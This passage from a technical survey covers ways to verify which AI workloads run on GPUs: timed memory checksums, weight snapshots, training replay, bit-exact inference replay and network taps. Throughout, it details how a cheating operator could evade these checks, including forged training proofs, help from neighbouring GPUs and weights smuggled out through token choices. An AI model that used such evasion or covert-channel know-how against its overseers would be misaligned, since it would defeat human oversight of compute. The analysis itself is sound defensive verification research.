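*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU. A GPU runs many thousands of threads at once, so an attacker has many more places to hide extra work than on a sensor. SAGE's checksum program is designed to keep all the threads busy.

1. The verifier is a program in an SGX enclave, a protected region of the host's Intel processor. It copies the checksum program into the GPU's memory, followed by pseudo-random data.
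2. The enclave starts its timer and sends a different challenge to each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors, the blocks that do its computing.
3. Each multiprocessor runs 2,048 threads with 32 registers each, which uses up all its registers. A thread repeatedly reads a location that depends on its checksum so far, then adds the contents to the checksum. A read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, and the threads fill the wait with additions and bit shifts that also affect the result.
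4. The GPU adds up the threads' checksums and returns the total. The enclave checks the time and computes the same total itself.
5. If both are right, the enclave and the GPU use the checksum as a short-lived secret to agree on an encryption key. The checksum program then checks the customer's program and launches it, and the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with the key.

In 100 runs the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which a GPU running the unmodified program would exceed about once in 200 runs. They then simulated an attack by adding one no-op to the program's 428 instructions. The minimum time rose to 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so the test caught the change.

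SAGE adds less than 5 per cent, not counting encryption, to the running time of a customer's GPU programs if they run for longer than about 14 milliseconds. The verifier has to compute the expected checksum, which took 102 seconds on the Intel host, about 200 times as long as on the GPU.

A known attack on this fast version is to run a modified copy of the checksum program that reads the bytes of the original. To prevent that, the program has to rewrite one of its own instructions on every pass through its loop, which ties the code it reads to the code it runs. But the A100 keeps using the old instruction from its cache unless the loop is too long to fit there, and with such a long loop it ran at only 75 per cent of its peak, leaving idle capacity that an attacker could use. Ivanov and colleagues brought the GPU back to full use by adding an inner loop, but the checksum then took 12.4 seconds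 and the Intel host needed 39 minutes to verify it. They think Nvidia could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the cache.

A bigger limitation for memory checks is that SAGE reads very little memory. The checksum covers at most 524,288 four-byte values, or about 2 MB, and the A100s in the tests had 40 GB, so a hidden model could stay in the rest of the HBM throughout. Ivanov and colleagues calculate that each location within the 2 MB has a 0.85 per cent chance of never being read, which would leave about 4,500 locations unread in a typical run. SAGE is evidence that a known program fully occupies the GPU's processor, but the verifier still needs a fill to learn anything about the memory.

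SAGE's assumptions suit a cloud customer who worries about hackers. Ivanov and colleagues trust the hardware and firmware and exclude physical attacks on the enclave. A prover that owns the server could extract an Intel signing key, as the TEE.fail team did, and use it to fake the enclave and its timer. SAGE also assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's clock speed. A prover that ran the chip 1 per cent faster than the verifier believed would gain 5 milliseconds, more than twice the 2.3-millisecond gap between the average time and the time limit.

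The prover could also pass the challenge to a second A100. Ivanov and colleagues would detect a remote GPU by making the test so short that the network delay stands out. The half-second version is far too long for that in a data centre, where an RDMA round trip takes one or two microseconds and the time limit leaves room for a delay more than a thousand times as long. If the timing noise shrank in proportion to the running time, the checksum would have to finish in less than half a millisecond for the network delay to be detectable. In a test that short, noise from the connection to the GPU would probably dominate.

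### Moving the timer outside

Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, do without the enclave. Their timer is a separate microcontroller with its own cable to the device. They also replace SAGE's hand-designed checksum with a polynomial, because the computer scientists Gligor and Woo had proved lower bounds on the time and memory needed to evaluate it. The algorithm, MULTIPASS, starts from zero and updates its result for every word *v* in memory:

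result ← (result × *x* + (*v* ⊕ *s*)) mod *p*

Here *p* is a prime, *x* is a random number from the verifier, and ⊕ compares two words bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. The device computes a new value of *s* for each word from other random numbers that the verifier sent. It goes through the memory many times in a scrambled order.

Doku and Dinda tried this on a RockPro64, a hobbyist board with an ARM processor. Five hundred passes over 192 KB of on-chip memory took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. Swapping one word out to the board's DRAM in each pass added about 4 milliseconds. Swapping it to a faster hiding place added about 1 millisecond, still more than five standard deviations. They report no missed attacks and, with two of their three detection rules, no false alarms. But one of those two rules flags the most extreme 5 per cent of honest runs, so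 it should have produced a few false alarms.

One pass over the board's 4 GB of DRAM took almost half an hour, and at that rate an H200's 141 GB would take about 16 hours. In the DRAM test, one 512-byte read and write to flash storage added 3.6 seconds. That is much longer than it should take, so something else in the setup probably slowed down too.

A GPU could go faster by splitting the work between its cores. Doku and Dinda argue that nobody can split it, since each step uses the result of the step before. But the final result is only a sum in which each term (*v* ⊕ *s*) is multiplied by a power of *x*. One core could process the first half of the words to get *A* while another processed the remaining *n* words to get *B*. The answer is then

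(*A* × *xⁿ* + *B*) mod *p*

The RockPro64 has several cores, and software on the board switches off the spare ones. Cheating software could leave one of them running and finish in about half the time, saving several seconds when it only has to hide a delay of a few milliseconds. A verifier would have to keep every core busy, as SAGE does.

Repeated passes are also less useful against hidden data than against malware. Malware that must keep running needs space in every pass, so the delay it causes grows with the number of passes. A hidden AI model doesn't need to run during the test, so the prover can copy it out once, restore the fill, and copy it back afterwards. This causes the same delay whether the test makes one pass or 500.

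### Four measurements of a GPU

Monfared and colleagues looked for signs of GPU activity that a verifier could use without trusting the GPU or its host. They tried four measurements, which use different parts of the chip, on Nvidia's H100 and on the T4, an older and smaller GPU.

| Measurement | Task | Tested on | Effect of other work or of moving the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzles | Find an input whose hash is below a target, using 1 MB of memory per thread | T4 | A language model using 9 GB slowed the answers more than one using 2 GB |
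| Repeated squaring | Square a large number over and over, in hundreds of separate chains | T4 | Models slowed the answers when they used the same general-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzles | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory residency | Hash 60 GB of random data | H100 | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer with the data in host memory |

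The time needed to solve the hash and matrix puzzles depends on luck, because the GPU keeps trying until it finds a solution. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the verifier would need about 100 solutions to estimate the average time to within 10 per cent, and 10,000 for 1 per cent. Repeated squaring takes a much more predictable amount of time. Monfared and colleagues check a matrix product against its inputs using five random vectors, which gives a wrong product at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing. Their method is similar to Alpay and Başaran's.

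The residency test is the closest of the four to a memory spot check. For each challenge, the GPU scrambles the stored data using the verifier's new random numbers, then runs many copies of Argon2id, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory. The order in which Argon2id reads the data depends on its earlier results, so the prover can't prepare the answer or fetch the right pieces in advance. The GPU then combines the outputs into one hash and returns it.

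Monfared and colleagues could still clearly distinguish HBM from host memory when they ran the test remotely, and when the GPU had just accessed the data. Host memory was the only slower location they tried. NVLink is about seven times as fast as PCIe 5, so a 350-millisecond delay would shrink to about 50 milliseconds if the data were on a neighbouring GPU. A verifier could still measure that delay, but this case should be tested.

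Over ten minutes, Monfared and colleagues also measured how the tests affected a GPU that was running a language model. The three computing tasks, which ran continuously, noticeably increased power use and slowed the model. The residency test ran only at random moments and had a negligible effect on either. Its main drawback is that it occupies 60 GB, three-quarters of an H100's memory, which would leave an honest operator 20 GB for its own model.

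None of the four measurements proves that the GPU ran a particular computation correctly. Monfared and colleagues describe them only as indicators that might support a future protocol. A late answer suggests that something else is using the GPU, but the verifier can't tell from the delay whether it is the declared model or a hidden one.

### A task that GPUs do slowly

*PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) describes a proof of sequential memory execution, which shows that a device made a long series of memory accesses one after another. The device fills 1 GiB with blocks generated from a seed. In each step it reads eight blocks, and the contents of each block determine which one it reads next. It then overwrites one block with a value that depends on the block's old contents and on everything it has just read. A running hash records the whole history.

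The full task has 67 million steps, so the device overwrites each block four times on average. A device that stored none of the blocks would have to do about ten times as much computing to reconstruct them. The verifier checks 128 randomly chosen steps against hashes that the device committed to, rather than repeating the task.

Condrey ran the task on 17 CPU platforms, where each step took roughly 2 to 4 microseconds. The whole task takes two to three minutes on modern hardware. He also ran a smaller version, with 64 MiB of data, on a single thread on each of four GPUs (a T4, an L4, an A100 and an H100). The GPUs took 14 to 19 times as long per step as the CPUs in the same machines. A GPU's high bandwidth doesn't help when each read has to finish before the next can start.

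However, slow memory access explains only a small part of these times. A step on the A100 took 121 microseconds, but its nine reads would take only about 3 microseconds at SAGE's upper figure of 500 cycles each and the 1.5 GHz clock speed Condrey assumes. Hashing probably took most of the rest, and better GPU code might speed it up. Similarly, Condrey estimates 450 nanoseconds of memory delay per step on a CPU, but the fastest CPU took 1,783 nanoseconds. If computation accounts for much of the difference, a custom chip could gain more than the 30 per cent he allows for.

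Whatever the exact ratio, a verifier should not use this task to confirm that an H100 is present, because the prover could answer faster with an ordinary CPU. Repeated squaring may have the same weakness, and Monfared and colleagues rate it as easier to hand to other hardware than the hash puzzles or the residency test. Judging by Condrey's figures, HBM seems to be only about 1.3 times as fast as ordinary DDR5 memory for a single random read. HBM's advantage is its bandwidth, so a test meant to show that data is in HBM has to make many reads at once.

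### Reading 141 GB in 29 milliseconds

Suppose the verifier has filled all 141 GB of an H200's HBM and asks for a hash that depends on every byte and on a fresh random number. At the datasheet bandwidths, reading the data takes 29 milliseconds from the GPU's own HBM, about 0.3 seconds from other GPUs over NVLink and 2.2 seconds from the host over PCIe 5. A real hashing program would be somewhat slower, but a 60-millisecond deadline would still easily exclude a prover that kept all the data on other GPUs or on the host, even if the verifier timed the answer over an ordinary local network.

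A prover could keep 1 per cent of the fill in host memory and still pass, because the GPU can fetch that part while it reads the rest from HBM. Reading everything 100 times would not help, because the prover needs to fetch the missing part only once. The verifier would do better to make the test as short as possible and add challenges that each read one random location, which need much tighter deadlines.

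The prover can also split the work across several chips. A hash that uses all of an H200's bandwidth must process many pieces of data in parallel, so different GPUs can process different pieces. Two H100s could each hold half the fill. At about 3,000 GB per second, each would read its half in 24 milliseconds, and the pair would finish before the H200. A strictly sequential hash would prevent this, but it would use so little bandwidth that the verifier could no longer distinguish HBM from slower memory.

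| What the prover uses | Approximate reading time | Does a 60-millisecond deadline exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed H200, with the fill in host memory | 2.2 seconds | yes |
| The claimed H200, with the fill on NVLink neighbours | 0.31 seconds | yes |
| The claimed H200, with 1% of the fill in host memory | 29 milliseconds | no |
| Two H100s with half the fill each | 24 milliseconds | no |
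| Another H200 with a copy of the fill | 29 milliseconds | no |
| A newer GPU with more and faster memory | less than 29 milliseconds | no |

A deadline sets only a minimum standard for the hardware that answered. The prover may have used a better chip or several weaker ones together, since passing the message to other GPUs in the same data centre would add only microseconds. If a newer GPU finished suspiciously early, the prover could delay the reply.

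### The kind of chip and the individual chip

Rounding errors can provide some evidence about the kind of chip that ran a calculation. GPUs of different designs may add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the last digits of the result. Monfared and colleagues propose running a fixed set of calculations, turning the rounding errors into a short fingerprint, and using it to scramble the 60 GB before the residency test. A GPU of a different design would produce a different fingerprint and return the wrong hash.

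They call this an extra signal, not a secure way to identify the hardware. Because the input is fixed, a prover could calculate the fingerprint once on a genuine H100 and copy it to any other machine. Using new inputs for each challenge would make copying harder, but the fingerprint would probably still not distinguish an H200 from a pair of H100s, because both models use the same processor.

No test of this kind can tell apart two H200s with the same fill, because they do the same arithmetic at almost the same speed. Bursuc and colleagues accept this limit in their protocols, in which the device never reports an identity. They assume the verifier can identify the device in some other way, such as by looking at it.

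**Physical inspection** is the most direct test. An inspector can connect the verifier's cable to one server and disconnect all the others, so no other machine can reply. This takes time and interrupts the operator's work. It also identifies the server only while someone watches it or its seals stay intact, and the Supermicro case showed how easily someone can move serial-number stickers to another machine.

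**A secret key** inside the chip would let it sign its answers, so the verifier could check the chip's identity from anywhere. However, the prover could extract the key and sign answers on other hardware. Even if nobody has extracted the key, a signature shows only that the named chip handled the answer, not that its memory contained the data. The named H200 could have no fill in its memory, get the answer from its neighbour, sign it and send it on with a delay of a few microseconds. Similarly, SAGE's temporary key links later messages to the GPU that computed the checksum, but doesn't show which GPU that was.

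**A hardware fingerprint** identifies a chip by small manufacturing differences, so the prover has no stored key to steal. Engineers call a circuit that turns such differences into a repeatable response a *physically unclonable function*. Ivanov and colleagues considered using existing GPU versions to generate random numbers for SAGE, but rejected them because some require a GPU reset and others depend on conditions the attacker controls, such as the supply voltage. A prover that runs its own data centre also controls the voltage. For fingerprints based on speed, temperature and age can change a chip's timing, and a fast chip can imitate a slower one by waiting.

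The verifier also has to record a fingerprint while it knows which chip it is measuring, so it needs at least one inspection. After that, the named chip could still supply its fingerprint while a neighbouring chip supplied the contents of memory. To prevent this, the verifier would need a single calculation that depends on both the fingerprint and the memory contents, and that the two chips could not split between them and still finish by the deadline. Until someone devises one, disconnecting the neighbour is more reliable.

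## Linking memory contents to the declared AI workload

Filling a GPU's memory with random noise can show that the memory is full, but no model can run while the noise is there. To test the claim that a particular model served particular requests on this GPU, the verifier has to query the job's own data while the job is running, then check whether the declared computation would have produced that data.

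### What a job keeps in memory

Suppose an H200 serves a language model with 30 billion parameters in 48 layers. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 60 GB. For each token (a word or part of one) in a conversation, the model also stores intermediate results that it needs to produce later tokens. These *cached attention values* take up about 0.2 MB per token in a typical model of this shape, or 1.2 GB for a conversation of 6,000 tokens. With 64 such conversations in progress, the cache takes up about 75 GB. That leaves about 6 GB for software and for *activations*, the short-lived results that one layer passes to the next.

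Training the same model takes more memory. A common recipe uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (which way to change it), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for *optimizer state*, the running averages that set the size of each change. That comes to 480 GB for this model, so training needs at least four H200s before counting activations.

| Data | Size in this example | How long it stays the same | When the verifier can know its value |
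|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, while serving | 60 GB | until the operator loads another model | in advance |
| Cached attention values | 75 GB | until the conversation ends | after replaying the conversation |
| Activations | a few GB | milliseconds at most | after a replay, if it knows the exact moment |
| Weights, gradients and optimizer state, while training | 480 GB | one training step | after replaying the training from an earlier saved copy |

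Weights are the easiest memory contents to challenge. The prover commits to them block by block before the job starts, and the verifier asks for random blocks while the job runs. Only the block has to meet the deadline, and the hashes that link it to the commitment can follow.

With cached values, the verifier doesn't know the correct contents when it sends a probe. The probe can record the time and a hash of the reply, while the prover notes which conversation and token the block belonged to. If the verifier later replays that conversation, it should get the same bytes. The probe has to make its record immediately because an honest operator won't keep the data for long. *Managed-Retention Memory* (2025), which proposes a new type of memory, starts from the observation that most inference data doesn't need to persist.

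The prover also has to keep a map of its memory. *The HBM Fragmentation Problem in LLM inference* describes how cached values, activations and parts of the model enter and leave memory on different timescales, leaving scattered gaps. Data for a new conversation is stored wherever there is room, so the verifier needs the map to know what an address should hold, and has to test the map as well. Cankaya's open problems include a challenge protocol that could handle such varied data without disrupting normal work.

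### Shavit's snapshots

The idea of using a chip's memory as evidence of the AI work it has done comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). The proposal is mainly about training, and works like this:

1. At random moments that the prover can't prepare for, firmware on the chip pauses its work and copies the weights in HBM to storage that the prover controls.
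2. The firmware hashes the copy. It either keeps the hash in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the prover has to produce the weights and a *training transcript*, which consists of the training data, the settings and a series of saved weights leading up to the snapshot.

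A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a piece of it. Shavit argues that a piece is enough to identify the run, because a different run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same millions of numbers.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how large a run the verifier wants to catch. Suppose the prover owns *C* chips, each capable of *a* operations a day, and spreads *H* operations over *T* days. The run then occupies a share *u* = *H*/(*aTC*) of the chips. If each chip records *f* snapshots a day on average and inspections happen every *T*ₘ days, a chip in the run has at least one recent snapshot with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). To find an incriminating snapshot with probability *p*, the verifier has to inspect at least

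*s* = [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *uq*)] × *T*ₘ/*T*

chips in each period. For a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations over a year, the prover needs 314 H100s. If it owns 100,000, and each records a snapshot every ten days on average, monthly inspections of 63 chips give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. That is 771 chips a year.

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year if the prover has 100,000 chips | If it has 10 million |
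|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The guarantee behind these figures applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit of *H* operations. A snapshot from the first *H* operations isn't incriminating, because the prover could have stopped there, so the calculation covers a second stretch of *H* operations.

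Even so, the number of inspections looks manageable for very large runs. Shavit estimates that if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching the 280-billion-parameter run anywhere would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

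The sample is only as reliable as the list of chips it is drawn from, so Shavit also proposes an international registry that tracks each chip from the factory onward. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a later online version of Cankaya's system overview, objected that Cankaya's scheme also needs such tracking. Cankaya agreed and treats tracking as a separate, mostly political problem.

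The firmware is the weakest part of Shavit's 2023 proposal. Chips would have to refuse any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer would have to sign only versions that record snapshots. A verifier might suspect the manufacturer of helping the prover, and many of the AI chips already sold by then lacked the necessary security features. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat such protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. If there is no way to verify which firmware a chip is running, he suggests letting the host processor manage the recording. But the TEE.fail attack recovered a host processor's signing key from traffic on the memory bus, so an inspector looking for a damaged chip might find nothing wrong.

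A memory spot check could take over from the firmware. Shavit considered having an outside server request the snapshots, but saw that the prover could swap the weights before passing the request on. A short deadline prevents this, because loading 60 GB of innocuous weights over PCIe 5 takes almost a second, while a reply from DRAM should take a fraction of a microsecond. As with any spot check, the verifier also has to rule out help from neighbouring servers.

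### Replaying parts of the training

A matching snapshot shows only that the weights were in memory when it was taken. The prover could have trained them elsewhere, or on forbidden data, and copied all 60 GB from a fast disk in six seconds. The verifier also needs evidence that the declared training produces these weights, but repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original.

Jia and colleagues had proposed a cheaper test in 2021, called *proof-of-learning*, for settling who owns a model. The trainer saves its weights at regular intervals. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring saves, repeats only the training between them, and checks that it ends up close to the second save:

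‖*W*ᵣ − *W*‖ < ε

Here *W* is the saved set of weights, *W*ᵣ is the result of the repeat, and ε is a tolerance for hardware noise.

Other researchers soon forged these proofs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes several methods. A forger can choose a starting point close to the final weights and present it as random, or invent training data that steers the model from one fake save to the next. The forger can also falsify a modest share of the saves and hope that the verifier, who can repeat only a few segments, picks others. The crudest method is to present the finished weights as the starting point and claim that no training took place.

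Choi and colleagues block the first two methods by computing the starting weights and the data order from the dataset. A forger who edits the data to steer the model therefore changes both and has to start again.

To detect falsified saves, the verifier uses the fact that a model remembers an example best just after training on it. The verifier measures how much the model improved on each declared example during its segment and compares this with examples that weren't in the training data. Suppose the model improved as little on 4 per cent of the declared examples as it did on the bottom 10 per cent of the unseen ones. If the prover had skipped every declared example, the figure would be about 10 per cent, so it can have skipped at most about 40 per cent. This test needs only a small sample of the data, so the verifier can apply it to every segment and repeat the training, which takes more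 computation, only for suspicious ones. The checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for the training run.

The methods caught every published attack in experiments with small language models, but they have no proof of security, and a government has the resources to look for new attacks. Shavit's problem is also harder than the original one, because a state hiding a forbidden run already has a genuine transcript to adapt and might spend more on the forgery than on the training. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training leading models, the model generates much of the data as it trains. The prover therefore can't commit to the data in advance, and Shavit doesn't see an obvious way to extend the method to this case.

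Replay works better for a model that is answering requests, because each request and its answer form a short, self-contained segment with no long history to forge.

### Why honest replays disagree

Rounding complicates both kinds of replay because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and its software groups them differently depending on the size of the job.

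*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the *batch size*, the number of inputs processed together, altered the results by up to about one part in ten million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in ten thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. Results in one compressed 8-bit format varied by as much as 0.03.

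If a verifier tolerates small differences, a cheating prover can hide information in them. A language model picks each token partly at random. If the prover has to use agreed random numbers, the verifier can predict nearly every pick. The exceptions occur when two tokens are so close that rounding might change which one is picked. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out in its answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates from those results that an attacker could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

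Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tried to remove the tolerance. He ran language models on rented Nvidia GPUs with ordinary, unmodified software and looked for what changes the last digits.

| What differed between two runs | Did the results differ? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | no, except for some models with compressed integer weights |
| The individual card (same GPU model) | no |
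| H100 or H200 | no |
| A100 or H100 | yes |
| Nvidia's CUDA software, version 12.8 or 12.9 | no |
| CUDA version 11.8 or 12.1 | yes, by 1–5 per cent in the model's internal values |
| The text of the other conversations in the batch | no |
| The number of other conversations in the batch | usually |

The exceptions in the first row came from *atomic additions*, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. They are the only truly random cause he found, and they have become rare in model-serving software. All other variation is determined by facts the prover can record: the GPU model, the exact weights, how the job is divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size normally changes during a job, so the prover needs to record just one extra whole number per step.

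An H100 and an H200 gave exactly the same digits, so even a perfect replay can't tell them apart.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, including the order of its additions and its approximations of functions such as exponentials. One lookup table takes up 4 GB. For a model with 4 billion parameters and a 4,000-token input, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared in one attention block, the part of a layer that relates tokens to each other. It also matched a complete pass through the model on an A100, for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. It failed on an H100 with a 100-token input, where 37.9 per cent of the values in one step differed because Nvidia's library had switched to a proprietary routine that the program doesn't yet model.

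Exact replay can expose an operator who adds an undeclared conversation to a batch, because the extra conversation may change the last digits of the results for the other conversations. An approximate replay would miss this. When Cankaya replayed A100 results directly on an H100, changing the batch size made no more difference to the results than changing the GPU.

Even exact replay won't always catch the extra conversation. Batch size stopped affecting the results when the models processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. When they generated answers, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical digits. DeepSeek has published software whose results never depend on batch size. It makes replay simpler, but it also removes this trace of hidden work, so a verifier might prefer the operator not to use it.

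The amount of computing needed looks reasonable for a small sample. Cankaya considers checking 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This check would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. About three server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day, and he allows at least ten times as many for imitating the GPU. That allowance is a guess, since he hasn't optimised the program. With the same allowance, his most demanding case, which has ten times as many conversations of 100,000 tokens each, would need about 2,750 processors.

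Training remains harder because some common training routines use atomic additions, so the prover would have to switch to existing deterministic versions. Baker and colleagues are somewhat reassured by experiments in which hardware noise was small compared with the signs of cheating in training. Allowing a tolerance may therefore be acceptable for training, though it would leave forgers some room to cheat.

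### Recording what happens between checks

Between memory challenges, the verifier needs a continuous record that the prover can't rewrite. One proposal would make this record beside the memory, and another would make it at the edge of the cluster.

Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains that each HBM device is a stack of memory layers on top of a base chip, so everything stored in the layers must pass through that chip. From there, Petrie's chiplet could take snapshots like Shavit's, record the instructions the GPU fetches, or check a random sample of calculations and data transfers. Unlike Shavit's firmware, it would not depend on the GPU's integrity. Several manufacturers use the HBM standard, so one design could fit different accelerators, and the chiplet's position inside the package would make it hard to tamper with.

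The chiplet couldn't keep a full record of memory traffic, because an H200 running at full memory bandwidth moves more than 400,000 TB through its HBM in a day. It would have to hash or sample the traffic instead, and it wouldn't capture work that stays in the GPU's caches. Both sides would still have to trust whoever made the chiplet.

*Network taps* could work with existing hardware. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a tap on every link into and out of a cluster hashes the data passing through and sends the verifier only the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the prover a copy of what the tap sends. The prover can hash its own copy of the traffic and check that the hashes match, which confirms that the tap isn't leaking secrets.

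The prover might try to hide messages in details that a replay can't check, such as unused fields in the packet headers or the gaps between packets. The tap therefore overwrites the unused fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Neither side can choose the random numbers, because each commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The prover could still send signals by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, but at a normal failure rate this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

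The complete device still needs to be built and tested. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite headers at that speed, so closing the gap seems to be an engineering problem.

A tap around a group of several hundred GPUs doesn't show which of them handled a request, and it doesn't record work that stays inside the group. The taps record the flow of data, so Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition that tests its state. He makes the taps the default because they are simpler and cheaper to install than memory probes.

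### One request from declaration to verdict

Suppose the H200 serving the 30-billion-parameter model is one of the operator's 1,000 named GPUs. Nobody has yet run all of the following steps together.

Before the night begins, the operator fixes its claim by committing to the model's weights and declaring the GPU, the software and how the work is divided. The verifier receives only hashes and general labels, and a list of approved models can use the same hashes.

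During the night a 5,400-token request arrives, and the model writes a 600-token answer. The tap hashes both along with all the other traffic, with no information about where one file ends and the next begins. The operator stores the plain data, logs the batch size at each step, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to this request. The hashes fix the input, the output and their approximate timing.

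At about 30 milliseconds per token, the answer takes 18 seconds. During that time, the verifier requests a random block of the H200's memory, which happens to hold cached values from this conversation. The reply arrives within the deadline. Cankaya suggests that the tap could hash challenges and replies like any other traffic, so the verifier never sees the bytes. The challenge and reply tie this conversation to the memory of one GPU at one moment, provided the verifier has ruled out help from other machines.

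These challenges will miss most conversations. If the verifier sends 459 challenges an hour, about 245 will land in cached values, while the GPU handles about 12,800 conversations in that time. The verifier should replay some of the conversations that those 245 challenges hit, because they test the link to the chip. It should also replay others picked at random from the tapped traffic, so that conversations the challenges miss can also be checked.

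A week later the verifier selects this request. The plain data goes into the isolated evaluation environment on the operator's site. Cankaya proposes placing at least three small computer clusters there, including one trusted by each side and one from a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and reruns the request. A fast, untrusted machine can do the heavy arithmetic, as long as it receives the inputs but not the expected answer. Each cluster then compares the result with the recorded answer and, in this case, with the cached values from the memory challenge.

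If everything matches and the use was permitted, the environment releases little more than the hashes it checked. The operator fails outright if it can't produce data that matches a hash. If the replay gives a different result, an investigation is needed, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the environment until the two sides find out why. A verifier could fake such a fault to leak one bit at a time, so the two sides also need to agree on how many faults to allow.

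*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes three other ways to protect the data: the prover recomputes inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier recomputes inside the prover's enclosure, or the prover supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared facility. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, about 30 A100s could prove 3,200 passes in a day. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding inside one with a practical amount of computation.

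| What the operator might have done | What could expose it | How it might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Served a different model | The replay gives different tokens | The sample misses it |
| Used the approved model for a forbidden request | The operator has to produce the request when the verifier selects its hash | The sample misses it, or the request looks harmless |
| Added a hidden conversation to a batch | The last digits of other answers change | The two batch sizes give the same digits |
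| Answered from another GPU | The cached values arrive late or not at all | The other GPU copies them to the named one as it works |
| Ran a separate job and kept the results inside | Nothing in these steps | It finds enough spare memory and computing time |

An operator could run the declared job on another GPU and easily copy the cached values to the named one. Each new token adds only 0.2 MB, which a 400-gigabit link can carry in four microseconds. The named GPU's memory would then match the declared job exactly while its processor sat idle or did something else. The operator gains little if the other GPU is also under inspection, because the declared work takes up that GPU's time instead.

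Replay gives the verifier one clue about a separate hidden job, because it shows how much computing the declared work needed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own hardware puts a tighter limit on hidden computing than power readings alone. The limit can't be exact, because energy per operation also depends on the accelerator, its firmware and its cooling.

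## How far full memory rules out other work

A prover can pass the memory challenges, the network taps and the replay while running a separate job on the named GPU, if it keeps the results inside the cluster. The verifier can try to exclude such a job by leaving no memory for it. This works well against large hidden models if they have no other storage, but much less well against small ones.

### Memory exhaustion protocols

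The most direct attempt to turn full memory into a guarantee is a December 2025 research note that introduced *memory exhaustion protocols*. Its author developed the ideas with Nathan Sheffield, who works on the theory of computing with full memory. Sheffield has not reviewed the note, and its author expects it to contain errors, so its results are sketches rather than established theorems.

In such a protocol, the two sides exchange messages over a fixed period, and the verifier then decides whether to report a violation. The author wants three properties:

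- If the prover computes anything other than the declared job or a set of harmless computations, the verifier reports it at least 99 per cent of the time.
- The verifier never reports an honest prover.
- Making the declared job checkable no more than doubles its running time or memory, apart from a fixed start-up cost.

The author admits that the first property is too strict but hasn't found a better definition. A language model produces intermediate results in its middle layers, and a prover that reads them has technically computed something it didn't declare.

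The note describes three models of the prover's hardware, in increasing detail. The simplest has one memory and a processor that reads or changes one cell at a time. The second has a GPU, a CPU and a disk, joined by links of limited speed. The note leaves the third, which has several GPUs, for later, so it offers no protection against help from a neighbouring machine.

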